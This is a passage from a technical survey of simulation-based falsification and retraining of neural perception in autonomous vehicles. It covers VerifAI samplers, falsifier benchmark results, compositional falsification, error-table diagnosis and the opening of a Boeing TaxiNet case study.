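The 2021 work also allowed searches with several objectives. An engineer ranks them in a rulebook, a graph in which an arrow from one objective to another means that the first is more important. The engineer can leave some pairs unranked. Run A is a worse violation than run B if, for every objective on which B scores lower, A scores lower on a more important one. Suppose A comes half a metre too close to a pedestrian at a legal speed, while B keeps its distance but breaks the speed limit. If the rulebook puts pedestrian distance above the speed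 limit, A is the worse violation. If it doesn't rank the two objectives, neither run is worse and the sampler stores both.

The bandit sampler records which objectives each run violates. It keeps only the combinations of violated objectives that no other combination outranks, and rewards the buckets that produced them. When a run violates more than any earlier run, the sampler drops the counts for the combinations that the new one outranks and continues with the new one.

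In the experiment, five other cars drove towards a junction at the same time as the ego car, and each objective required the ego car to stay 5 metres from one of them. The table shows how many objectives the worst run violated.

| Ranking of the objectives | One simulator | Five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Partial | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complete | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers also gave the cross-entropy sampler a single objective that a run violates only by violating all five, and the sampler found no counterexample. The score for such an objective is the largest of the five margins, so it depends only on the car that stayed farthest away, and coming close to the other four doesn't change it. Part of the bandit's advantage therefore comes from receiving five scores where cross-entropy received one. The comparison also covers only one scenario, and a run in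 which a car comes close to five others in turn is not obviously more useful to an engineer than five runs with one violation each. The method makes more sense for objectives of different kinds. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) applied it to models that predict where other road users will go, using several error measures ranked by priority. Chang, Xu and colleagues at Berkeley later extended rulebooks to priorities that change during a run.

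### How other falsifiers perform

Falsification tools compete every year in ARCH-COMP, which uses mostly models of engines, aircraft and controllers written in Simulink. VerifAI was not among the eight tools in 2026. The organisers plan to admit models written in Python, which VerifAI uses, so a direct comparison may become possible. For now, the competition allows an indirect comparison through some tools that use the same kinds of search as VerifAI. ATheNA combines simulated annealing with hints its developers write by hand for each problem. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation. Among the newcomers, CRLFal trains a network by trial and error to produce failures, and GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose tests.

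Each tool searches ten times for a violation of each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per search. The table shows how many searches succeeded and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations the successful ones took. These results are from the version of the contest in which every tool must use the same input format. Khandait and colleagues also report results for plain random sampling.

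| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 10 (14) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting up | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| A timing rule for the gaps in a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (32) | 10 (5) | 7 (251) |

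Random sampling found a violation in all ten searches for about half the requirements in this version. On the last three in the table, simulated annealing was slower than random sampling, and Bayesian optimisation was only slightly faster. On the first requirement, which is harder, Bayesian optimisation found violations that random sampling never did. An engineer should therefore try random or Halton sampling first, and judge any active sampler by how much it improves on them. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it spread its 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for a model. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, because no tool was best throughout and several needed manual tuning for each problem.

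None of these models contains a camera network or rendered images, so the results are only a rough guide to VerifAI's main use. In that use, a failure may depend on a colour or a shadow, and ρ probably changes abruptly more often.

### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro got the car above 120 mph with a single simulation, while random sampling failed to do so in 15,000 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explain how this is possible. Their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives a language model the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten latest tests. For each test, the prompt includes ρ, some of the outputs and the moment that determined ρ. From the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the model can infer that the car goes fastest with full throttle and no braking. In their simulation, that input took the car to 120.2 mph at the 20-second mark. Random sampling almost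 never draws full throttle at every point in time.

They tested it on 21 requirements from the 2025 contest. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's rules and models. With GPT-5 mini and at most 100 simulations per search, it did best on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six, it found a violation with the first simulation every time. A test with a smaller model suggests how much the names matter. That model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit when given only numbered inputs and past scores, and it failed in one of ten searches. With the names and the formula, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations and never failed.

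Some successes are not evidence that the language model reasoned about the system. On one requirement for a magnetic levitation controller, even the version without names succeeded with its first simulation in all ten searches, while random sampling never did. This is likely because the language model proposes simple inputs, such as a constant value, and one such input happens to violate the requirement. The contest's models are also public and have been in use for years, so a language model's training data may include them.

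LLM-Falsifier found no failures for four requirements. Two of them concern gears, where ρ takes only a few values and so can't guide the language model's search. On another requirement for the levitation controller, it found a failure in only one of ten searches, while random sampling, with its larger budget, succeeded in all ten after 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier is also slow, with GPT-5 mini taking about 82 seconds per test on the car model. The whole study cost around $100. This overhead is hard to justify for a model that runs in a second but reasonable for a driving simulator that needs a minute or more.

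VerifAI's features have meaningful names too, such as the time of day or the colour of a car, so a language model could serve as another sampler. It would probably be good at proposing short gaps, high speeds and slow reactions. The orange car is a harder case, because a car's colour doesn't make it physically more dangerous. A language model might link an orange car to a traffic cone, but a camera network may have other weaknesses that nobody could guess in advance. A sampler that spreads its tests evenly is still the safer choice for finding those.

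## Searching the network and the rest of the system separately

VerifAI's samplers pick tests in different ways, but each test runs the whole closed loop. If the system has a camera, the simulator must render an image at every time step and the network must process it. Much of this computation goes into runs where the network's output doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a slow car with a working radar will stop in time even if its camera network misses the obstacle, and a fast car that starts too close will crash even if the network is perfect.

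*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) proposed finding these cases first, without rendering anything. The method, which predates VerifAI, searches the rest of the system with a simple stand-in for the network, then looks for the network's errors on pictures of the cases it found. It runs the network and the rest of the system together only to confirm a suspected failure. The conference paper used one stand-in, a network that is always right. The journal version, which has the same title (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2019), added a second that is always wrong.

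### The algorithm

The method sorts starting conditions, such as the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, in five steps:

1. Replace the network with one that is always right, and simulate the system from many starting conditions. Call the set that satisfies φ U⁺.
2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong. Call the set that satisfies φ U⁻.
3. Remove U⁻ from U⁺. What remains is the "region of uncertainty", where the car is safe with a perfect network and unsafe with an always-wrong one.
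4. Search the real network for misclassified pictures, using only pictures that can occur in this region.
5. Map each misclassified picture back to a starting condition, run the complete system from there with the real network, and keep the runs that violate φ.

The first two steps don't need images, because the simulator has the obstacle's position and can give the controller the right or wrong answer directly. The researchers used Breach for these steps and for the last one.

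The algorithm also returns the starting conditions that fail in step 1. Retraining cannot fix these failures, because the car crashes even with a perfect network. The engineer has to change the controller, the brakes or the permitted speed.

If a misclassification is harmless in step 5, the search can continue. Seshia and colleagues describe a loop in which the system-level tool updates the region and passes it back to the network search. The loop ends when the tools run out of resources or determine whether the system can fail. In principle it could end in a proof, but that would require a verifier to establish the safe regions and cover everything between them. Breach estimates the regions from simulations, so their boundaries are approximate.

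### A sketch with two variables

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at a speed v between 0 and 30 m/s, from a distance d between 0 and 100 metres. It brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as its camera or radar detects the obstacle. The camera has a range of 100 metres and the radar 25 metres. The car needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s and 36 metres at 24 m/s.

With a perfect camera network, the car stops whenever d is greater than v²/16. With an always-wrong network, it doesn't brake until the radar detects the obstacle, so at 20 m/s or more it always crashes.

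| Starting condition | Perfect network | Always-wrong network | Share of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to stop | crashes | crashes | 19% |
| Enough room, below 20 m/s | stops | stops | 61% |
| Enough room, 20 m/s or faster | stops | crashes | 20% |

The first three steps therefore remove four fifths of the space. To get 1,000 tests in the remaining fifth, a random search of the whole space would need about 5,000 rendered runs. At a minute each, those runs would take 83 hours instead of 17. The simulations with idealised networks take extra time, but not much.

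The saving depends heavily on the radar. If its range were 60 metres, the region of uncertainty would vanish, because no car in the sketch needs more than 57 metres to stop. Without a radar, the region would grow to 81% of the space, and the method would save little. The method works best when something else in the system can make up for the network's mistakes.

### The emergency-braking experiment

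The researchers tried the full method on a Simulink model of a car with a four-speed automatic transmission and an emergency braking system. The car starts at 0 to 40 mph, with a stationary vehicle 0 to 60 metres ahead. Radar measures the distance to that vehicle up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and an image classifier, and enters a warning mode when the classifier detects a vehicle. As the danger grows, the system switches to automatic braking and then to full braking to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash. The specification was that the distance never falls to zero.

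In simulations with the two idealised classifiers, every starting distance in the region of uncertainty was above 30 metres. The researchers then analysed two real classifiers, Inception-v3 and the older AlexNet, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested both on pictures of one car on a two-lane desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

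For each classifier, the researchers spread 1,000 points evenly over this space, rendered a picture for each point, and recorded whether the classifier detected the car. They then interpolated between the points to get a rough map of where the classifier fails. In the general procedure, the tool adds points until the map disagrees with the classifier on no more than a chosen share of new pictures. This loop isn't guaranteed to end, although in the researchers' experience it always did. On 300 random pictures, the final maps were wrong about AlexNet 26 times and about Inception-v3 52 times.

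Inception-v3 recognised the car more often than AlexNet, which tended to miss it in the middle of the road. This suggested that AlexNet's training data had too few pictures of cars there. The researchers therefore chose starting conditions from the region of uncertainty, put the other car in the middle of a dark picture, and ran the complete model with AlexNet. They then moved the car sideways in two of the failing cases.

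| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Sideways position | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 (far right) | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 (far left) | 12.41 |

For this specification, ρ is the smallest distance during the run. A value of −24.60 means the simulated car drove through the obstacle and ended up almost 25 metres beyond it, because the model doesn't simulate the impact. In the last two rows, the car stopped with about 9 and 12 metres to spare. Changing only the other car's sideways position was enough to change whether the car crashed, so the classifier was responsible.

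Three other candidates did not cause a crash. From 25 mph and 45 metres, for example, the car stopped 7.67 metres short. A classifier that was wrong throughout would have caused a crash from any point in the region, so AlexNet presumably recognised the car ahead at some stage of these runs. Step 5 is meant to identify such cases.

For Inception-v3, the researchers followed up one isolated error among many correct answers, on a picture of a car only 4.88 metres away, well within the radar's range. From that distance, the simulated car crashes at 4 mph or more whatever the classifier reports, so the error doesn't affect the outcome. In *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, Seshia (2017) had called a corner-case picture from the same network "a real hazard". If it is the same picture, that description doesn't apply to the car simulated here.

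The experiment shows that the method can find failures caused by a network, but it doesn't show how much time the method saves. The algorithm restricts the search from the start to the region where the classifier could matter, but the researchers mapped the classifier over the whole space and then looked up that region. In every published example, the distance feature equals the distance divided by 200 metres, so the 1,000 pictures covered distances up to 200 metres. Only about 150 of them showed a car in the relevant range, between 30 and 60 metres away. The researchers also reported no comparison with a direct search of the complete system.

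The second experiment skipped the steps that use idealised networks. In a modified version of Udacity's driving simulator, a car had to brake for cows using a small network that the researchers had trained on 800 pictures and that classified 95% of another 200 correctly. They varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. They found a cluster of misclassified pictures and one isolated case, and most of the simulations they ran with such pictures ended in a collision. The brake depended on the camera alone, so a car with an always-wrong network would have hit the cow from almost any starting point, and the skipped steps would have done little to narrow the search.

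### Does the real network lie between the two?

Discarding everything outside the region of uncertainty is safe only if the idealised networks bracket the real one. If U is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the real network, the method needs

U⁻ ⊆ U ⊆ U⁺

Seshia and colleagues write only that "it is expected" that U⁺ contains U⁻. This assumption is plausible for a car with an obstacle ahead, because missing the obstacle can only delay braking. The assumption can fail when a network also detects obstacles that aren't there.

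Suppose a car is about to set off on an empty road with a lorry behind it. With a perfect network, the car detects nothing and drives normally. With a network that is always wrong, it detects an obstacle from the start and never moves. Both runs are safe, so step 3 discards this starting condition. But a real network might work correctly for ten seconds and then report an obstacle that isn't there, making the car brake hard and the lorry hit it. The method would never search for this crash, because it treats a network that is always wrong as the worst case.

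A false alarm can also make the system safer with the real network than with the perfect one, by triggering the brakes early. The algorithm returns the failures from step 1 without running them on the complete system, although Dreossi and colleagues describe all their counterexamples as failures of the system with its actual network. Running them again in step 5 would show whether they are.

"Always wrong" has a clear meaning only for a classifier that answers yes or no, which is the kind the paper concentrates on. The network in the traffic cone scenario estimates a distance, and its estimate can be too high or too low by any amount. An engineer would need at least one stand-in that overestimates the distance and another that underestimates it.

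*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) gives a stricter condition for replacing a yes/no detector. The researchers combine the stand-in with a cautious model of the controller and the vehicle, and require that

lowest P(safe) with the stand-in ≤ P(safe) for the real system

Any safety level established with the stand-in then also holds for the real system. An always-wrong classifier meets this condition in the braking example but not in the lorry example.

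### Single pictures and long errors

Step 4 examines pictures one at a time, but a crash usually takes a series of errors. At 25 mph, a car takes 0.9 seconds to go from 40 metres from the obstacle to 30 metres, where the radar takes over. At ten pictures a second, the classifier has about nine chances to detect the obstacle. If it missed each picture independently with a probability of 10%, it would miss all nine once in a billion runs. But the pictures show the same obstacle in the same light, so a classifier that misses the first will probably miss the others, and the probability of missing all nine could be close to one in ten.

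An error rate for single pictures can't distinguish these cases. The complete run in step 5 can, but only for the starting conditions selected in step 4. If the classifier recognises a car at 55 metres but fails to recognise it from 50 metres to 30, a search that checks only the opening picture will miss the failure. Dreossi and colleagues left streams of images to future work.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows for errors related over time. The method divides the possible states into regions and records the largest perception error each run makes in each region it passes through. From these maxima it computes a bound that the largest error in a new run should exceed only with a small, chosen probability. If 100 runs each contribute 50 pictures from one region, the calculation uses 100 numbers,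 not 5,000, so it doesn't count near-identical pictures as independent evidence.

The simplified image space can hide failures too. Even 1,000 evenly spread points will probably miss a weakness confined to a twentieth of each feature's range. The emergency-braking pictures all had the same background. The researchers also defined by hand how a distance in the simulator corresponds to a position in the picture, and a mistake there would direct the search to the wrong pictures. A simulator that renders the scene itself avoids this problem.

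### What later tools kept

VerifAI kept Halton sampling, the system-level specification and the search over semantic features. Dreossi and colleagues list six uses for the toolkit, but comparing perfect and always-wrong networks is not among them. An engineer can still make this comparison by hand, since VerifAI accepts arbitrary code for the perception component. Code that reads the obstacle's position from the simulator would serve as the perfect network, and code that never reports an obstacle would serve as the worst case for a brake.

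The Berkeley group later used "compositional" for a different way of dividing the work. In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) split a Scenic scenario into stages and keep the network and the rest of the car together. In their example, one car follows another to a junction, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight. The tool simulates the approach until the distribution of end states settles, then starts all three continuations from the saved states instead of repeating the approach for each. For falsification, this improved the number of simulation steps needed to find a failure by more than 50%. The method requires a specification that a monitor can check from the current state alone, such as keeping a distance between 5 and 15 metres. A rule like "brake within two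 seconds of the warning" qualifies only if the state includes a timer.

Researchers who want proofs have developed substitutes for the network further. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, of Carnegie Mellon University and NASA Ames, replace perception networks with either worst-case or probabilistic models. A probabilistic model can be much less pessimistic than assuming the network is always wrong, because it reflects how often the real network errs. But *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) found that a single model for all conditions gives overly imprecise results, so it uses a separate model for each environment condition.

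*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise begins with a quick search. It divides the starting conditions into cells and simulates many samples from each, using a substitute for the perception system. Random sampling finds most of the failing runs. One confirmed failure marks the whole cell as unsafe, even though some of its starting conditions may be safe. Slower methods then attempt a proof for the remaining cells.

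## Using failures to diagnose and retrain networks

A search gives the engineer a list of failing tests but doesn't explain why they failed. The failures may share one cause or have many. VerifAI's error table helps the engineer find what the failures have in common and produce new training images for the network.

### The error table

Each row of the table is a failing test and each column is a feature. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explicit features, which the sampler sets, from implicit features, such as the main colour of the background, which describe the resulting image. The five invented rows below could come from a search for images in which a network misses a car. Position and brightness run from 0 to 1.

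| Test | Car | Road | Sideways position | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | white | forest | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 31 | white | forest | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 58 | red | city | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 77 | white | forest | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 90 | blue | forest | 0.7 | 0.15 |

The failures occur all across the road, but only in dark images. Three of the five show a white car on a forest road.

For ordered features, such as position and brightness, VerifAI uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the rows vary most. Here that direction is about (1.00, 0.04), so nearly all the variation is in position and the failures have similar brightness.

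A large value is harder to interpret. Dreossi and colleagues explain that it marks a "don't care", a feature that makes no difference to the failure, which fits the position column above. But when they analysed 500 real counterexamples and got 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, they concluded that the network was not robust to changes in position. Either interpretation can be true, because failures that happen only at the far left and far right also vary a lot in position. To distinguish these from failures spread evenly across the road, the engineer needs the passing tests as well as PCA on the failures. VerifAI can save the passing tests, although the example in its *Basic Usage* leaves this option off.

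For unordered features, such as the type of road, the analysis looks for values that often occur together. Ten such columns give 1,023 combinations of columns to check, or 175 if the engineer stops at three columns. In 13 of the 500 counterexamples, a white car was seen from behind on a forest road while the other cars faced the camera. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. This evidence is weak without a count of the passing images with the same combination. In the invented table, four of the five failures are on forest roads, but if 80% of all tests were on forest roads, this would not be evidence that the type of road matters.

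PCA can also mislead when failures have unrelated causes. If a network fails in darkness and in glare, the failures vary widely in brightness, although brightness is the problem. Clustering, which Fremont and colleagues list among the analyses for logged tests, groups similar tests so that the engineer can examine each group separately. It needs a measure of similarity, and Dreossi and colleagues define one for their images as the number of unordered features that differ plus the Euclidean distance between the ordered features. By this measure, two images with the same road and cars in slightly different places are 0.48 apart, while changing the road and one car model makes the distance 2.0. Clustering with this measure would therefore mostly group images by road and car model, even if darkness caused the failures.

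The table can also hold successes. In the search for training settings, or hyperparameters, for the hill-climbing car, it listed the settings that worked. Dreossi and colleagues suggest running PCA on the table to find which settings affect training most. They demonstrated the search only on this toy problem, and VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* warns that the example no longer runs easily because it depends on an outdated library.

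### Rules for when a detector fails

Most engineers can't act directly on a list of principal components. Kim, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2019) extracted readable rules instead, in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They tested SqueezeDet, a network that draws a box around each car in an image, on four traffic situations written in Scenic and rendered in Grand Theft Auto V.

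Kim and colleagues count an image as correct if the harmonic mean of the detector's precision and recall is above 0.8. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars that it finds. If an image shows two cars and the detector boxes both correctly but also boxes a shadow, its precision is 67% and its recall is 100%. The harmonic mean is exactly 0.8, so the image counts as a failure.

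For each situation they used 950 images to find rules and another 950 to test them. They tried two methods:

- A decision tree splits the images again and again, each time on the feature and threshold that best separate successes from failures. The conditions along one path through the tree form a rule.
- The anchor method starts from a single image and looks for a few conditions that keep the result the same while everything else varies. Rendering all those variations would take too long, so the researchers trained a simple model to predict the detector's success from the scene's features, and ran the method on that.

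They then added the best failure rule for each situation to its Scenic program and generated 500 new images.

| Situation | Rule for failure, simplified | Failures before | Failures with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | one car model, within 8.84 m, on one part of the island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| Car partly hidden by another | nearest car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather except "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
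| Three cars merging, sunrise ahead | before 8:00, "neutral" weather, first car at certain angles, third car's colour low in red | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, oncoming car over the line | three specific car models, two of them in specific colours | 10.4% | 57.3% |

According to the first rule, the detector did better when the car was more than about 11 metres away. This is useful to know because an engineer might expect nearby cars to be the easiest to detect. Scenic draws most features independently, so such a pattern is more likely to reflect a cause than one in recorded traffic, where rain and darkness, for example, may occur together.

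The fourth rule is much less useful. If the game's 14 car models and all colours are equally likely, as in the study's default settings, only about one scene in 180,000 meets the rule's conditions. The new images confirm that the detector often fails in such scenes, but fixing this weakness would hardly change the overall failure rate.

In the second situation, the game added pedestrians near the camera that were not in the Scenic program, and the detector often labeled them as cars. The researchers could not control the pedestrians or record them as a feature, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why the anchor method did worse there than in the other situations. They also fixed the camera's location in each situation, which makes patterns easier to find than across a whole city.

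The researchers also grouped images by which neurons in one layer of the detector were active. This generally improved the rules for success but tended to worsen the rules for failure, because no activity pattern was common among the failures.

### Varying one failure

An engineer can also use Scenic to test a suspicion or follow up a single failure. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 images of one to four cars, again from Grand Theft Auto V. On general test images it had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 92.6%. They then wrote one test set for sunny noons and another for rainy midnights. Precision was 85.7% at noon and 72.8% at midnight, while recall was 94.3% and 92.8%. In the dark and the rain, the detector still found most cars, but more of its boxes were wrong. The test changed the time and the weather together, so it does not show which was responsible. Two more test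 sets, for rainy noons and dry midnights, would separate the two effects.

To diagnose a single failure, the researchers chose an image of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which the detector reported three cars, a precision of 33.3%. They wrote programs that kept some features of the scene and varied the others, and generated 150 images from each program. If varying a feature raises precision a lot, the original value of that feature probably contributed to the failure.

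| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Small changes to position, angle and colour | 62.8% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position, with the car still close | 53.1% |
| Position, with the car still close and at the same angle | 52.4% |
| Background only | 50.5% |

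Fremont and colleagues conclude that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure, and that the background mattered least. The evidence on closeness is a 6.5-point difference (58.9% against 52.4%), which is small for sets of 150 images. Kim and colleagues' first rule also points to close cars, which makes the conclusion more plausible. The background may matter more than Fremont and colleagues suggest, because varying the model and colour helped far less when the background varied too.

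### Retraining on counterexamples

In a 2018 study, Dreossi and colleagues tested whether such failures make good training data. They built an image generator that pastes up to three cars onto a picture of a road, using 35 roads and 36 car models. It also varies the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. For each road, a person marks where cars may stand and how large they should look at the near and far ends, and the generator calculates the sizes in between. The images don't need to be labelled by hand, because the correct bounding boxes follow from where the generator puts the cars.

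After training on 1,500 random images from this generator, SqueezeDet reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on 750 others. The researchers then searched for counterexamples, meaning images on which precision or recall fell below 75%. They collected 1,500 with each sampling method, added half to the training set and kept the rest for testing. For comparison, they applied ordinary augmentation (cropping, mirroring and blurring) to half of the original training images.

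The table shows results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all the sampling methods.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With 750 counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With 750 from Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With 750 from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |
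| With 250 found with the help of the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The scores in the first row are low because the test set consists of images that the original detector got wrong. Almost any retraining would improve on them, so ordinary augmentation is the fairer baseline. Retraining on counterexamples gave precision about 7 to 10 points higher than ordinary augmentation did. Cross-entropy sampling, which tends to return similar failures, was the only method with worse recall than ordinary augmentation.

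The study doesn't compare the counterexamples with 750 additional random images from the generator, which would have been useful. Some of the gain may come from the counterexamples' new arrangements of cars and roads, which cropped copies lack. I doubt that this explains most of the gain, because only about 1% of random images were counterexamples, so 750 of them would have included about eight.

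The last row shows the results of using the error table to direct the search. The most frequent cars among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. Restricting the search to the patterns in the table produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining with 250 of the resulting images improved the detector about as much as retraining with 750 from random sampling, which is a good reason to analyse the table before retraining.

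### Replacing a small share of the training set

Adding images also makes the training set larger, which can help by itself. Fremont and colleagues avoided this by replacing images instead. Their baseline was 5,000 images from *Driving in the Matrix*, a data set that another group had made by taking screenshots while the game's own drivers roamed. A detector trained on it had trouble with cars that partly hide one another. The researchers wrote a short Scenic program to generate such scenes and replaced 250 of the training images, or 5% of the total, with images from the program. They repeated the training eight times with different random selections.

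| Training set | Precision, original test | Recall, original test | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the original data set | 72.9% | 37.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 5% overlapping cars | 73.1% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

The precision gain on overlapping cars is probably real, but the recall gain is small enough to be due to chance. Average precision, which combines the two, rose from 61.7% to 65.8% and varied less between runs.

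The new training images and the overlapping-car test came from the same program, so the detector may partly have learned what that program's images look like. A second experiment largely removes this problem because all its images came from Scenic. The baseline was 1,000 images of two cars placed at random. As the share of overlapping cars in the training set rose from 0 to 10, 20 and 30%, recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, 89.7% and 90.1%, with most of the gain achieved by 20%.

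The researchers also tried to repair the detector that had reported three cars where there was one. They replaced 400 of its 4,000 training images with images of close cars, and precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%. When they also required a shallow viewing angle, to match the original failure more closely, precision rose only to 84.0%. With 400 cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed image instead, it fell to 78.7%. Copies of one image are a weak baseline, but it makes sense that the new images helped less in general the more closely they resembled the one failure.

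### What retraining can break

A network uses the same weights for every image, so training that corrects its answers in one kind of scene can change them in others. Even a small drop in performance matters if it affects common scenes. Suppose overlapping cars make up 5% of what a camera sees. A drop of 0.4 points on everything else would cancel a gain of 7.6 points on overlapping cars, as in the experiment with 20% overlapping cars. A drop that small could easily go undetected in eight training runs.

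In most of the group's image experiments, the networks performed about as well on ordinary images after retraining as before. Replacing 5% of the *Matrix* images left the results on the original test almost unchanged. Training on close cars raised precision but lowered recall from 92.7% to 91.6%, so the detector drew fewer false boxes and missed slightly more cars.

Dreossi and colleagues checked whether retraining did harm over several rounds. In each round, they searched for counterexamples to the latest detector, added some to the training set, and tested the new detector on the original test set and every set of counterexamples found so far. The table gives precision, then recall, for the best detector of each round.

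| Detector | Original test | Counterexamples to the original | Counterexamples to round 1 | Counterexamples to round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
| Round 1 | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
| Round 2 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| Round 3 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary images improved each time, but in round 3 the detector got slightly worse on both older sets of counterexamples. Other detectors from that round, trained with different amounts of new data, fell to 71–75% precision on the oldest set. An engineer who tested only on ordinary images and the newest failures would miss these declines, so every old set is worth keeping as a permanent test.

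The first three searches took 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing difficulty as an informal sign of increasing assurance. That is reasonable for images this generator can produce, but it is little evidence about roads outside the generator's 35.

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) gives the clearest evidence that retraining on counterexamples can make a detector worse. Its method changes the positions, angles and colours of cars in the direction that most increases the detector's error, so its counterexamples are deliberately difficult, unlike failures found by random sampling. Retraining on them raised mean average precision on such images by 7 points but left it 15 points below the original 99.4% on ordinary images, which would be a net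 loss for a car that mostly encounters ordinary scenes.

All these experiments count boxes in single synthetic images, so they don't show whether a retrained car would crash less often. Seshia and colleagues proposed retraining on the misclassifications behind system-level failures, which fits the group's view that many perception errors are harmless. Fremont and colleagues did measure the whole system in the Boeing study, and found that adding failure cases to the existing training data worked no better than training from scratch on a larger new set.

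## The Boeing taxiing system, tested by simulation and analysed by proof

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing looks ahead, and from each picture a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, called the cross-track error (CTE), and its heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the runway. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing developed TaxiNet for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme as a simple prototype, with no plan to deploy it. Several research groups have since studied it or trained small networks for the same task. Some used simulation and others used proof, so TaxiNet is a good case for comparing the two methods.

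### Four thousand runs in a flight simulator

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. After drawing conclusions from a first round of experiments, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, in case differences between the two sites' computers had affected the results. The conclusions held, but all the published figures describe the Berkeley copy.

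The feature space had six dimensions, and a Scenic program set the range of each.

| Feature | Values in the tests |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Heading | up to 30° away from the runway's direction |
| Time of day | 6:00 to 18:00 |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25–100% |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |

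The rain starts at 25% because X-Plane seemed to show no rain below that. The researchers also tried a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because it had almost no effect.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In metric temporal logic, with CTE as a distance in metres, this is

G(CTE ≤ 1.5)

About four fifths of the runs started farther from the centreline than that and would have violated the formula immediately. For these tests the researchers used

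F[0,10] G(CTE ≤ 1.5)

where F means "eventually". The aircraft has ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and must then stay there until the run ends after 30 seconds.

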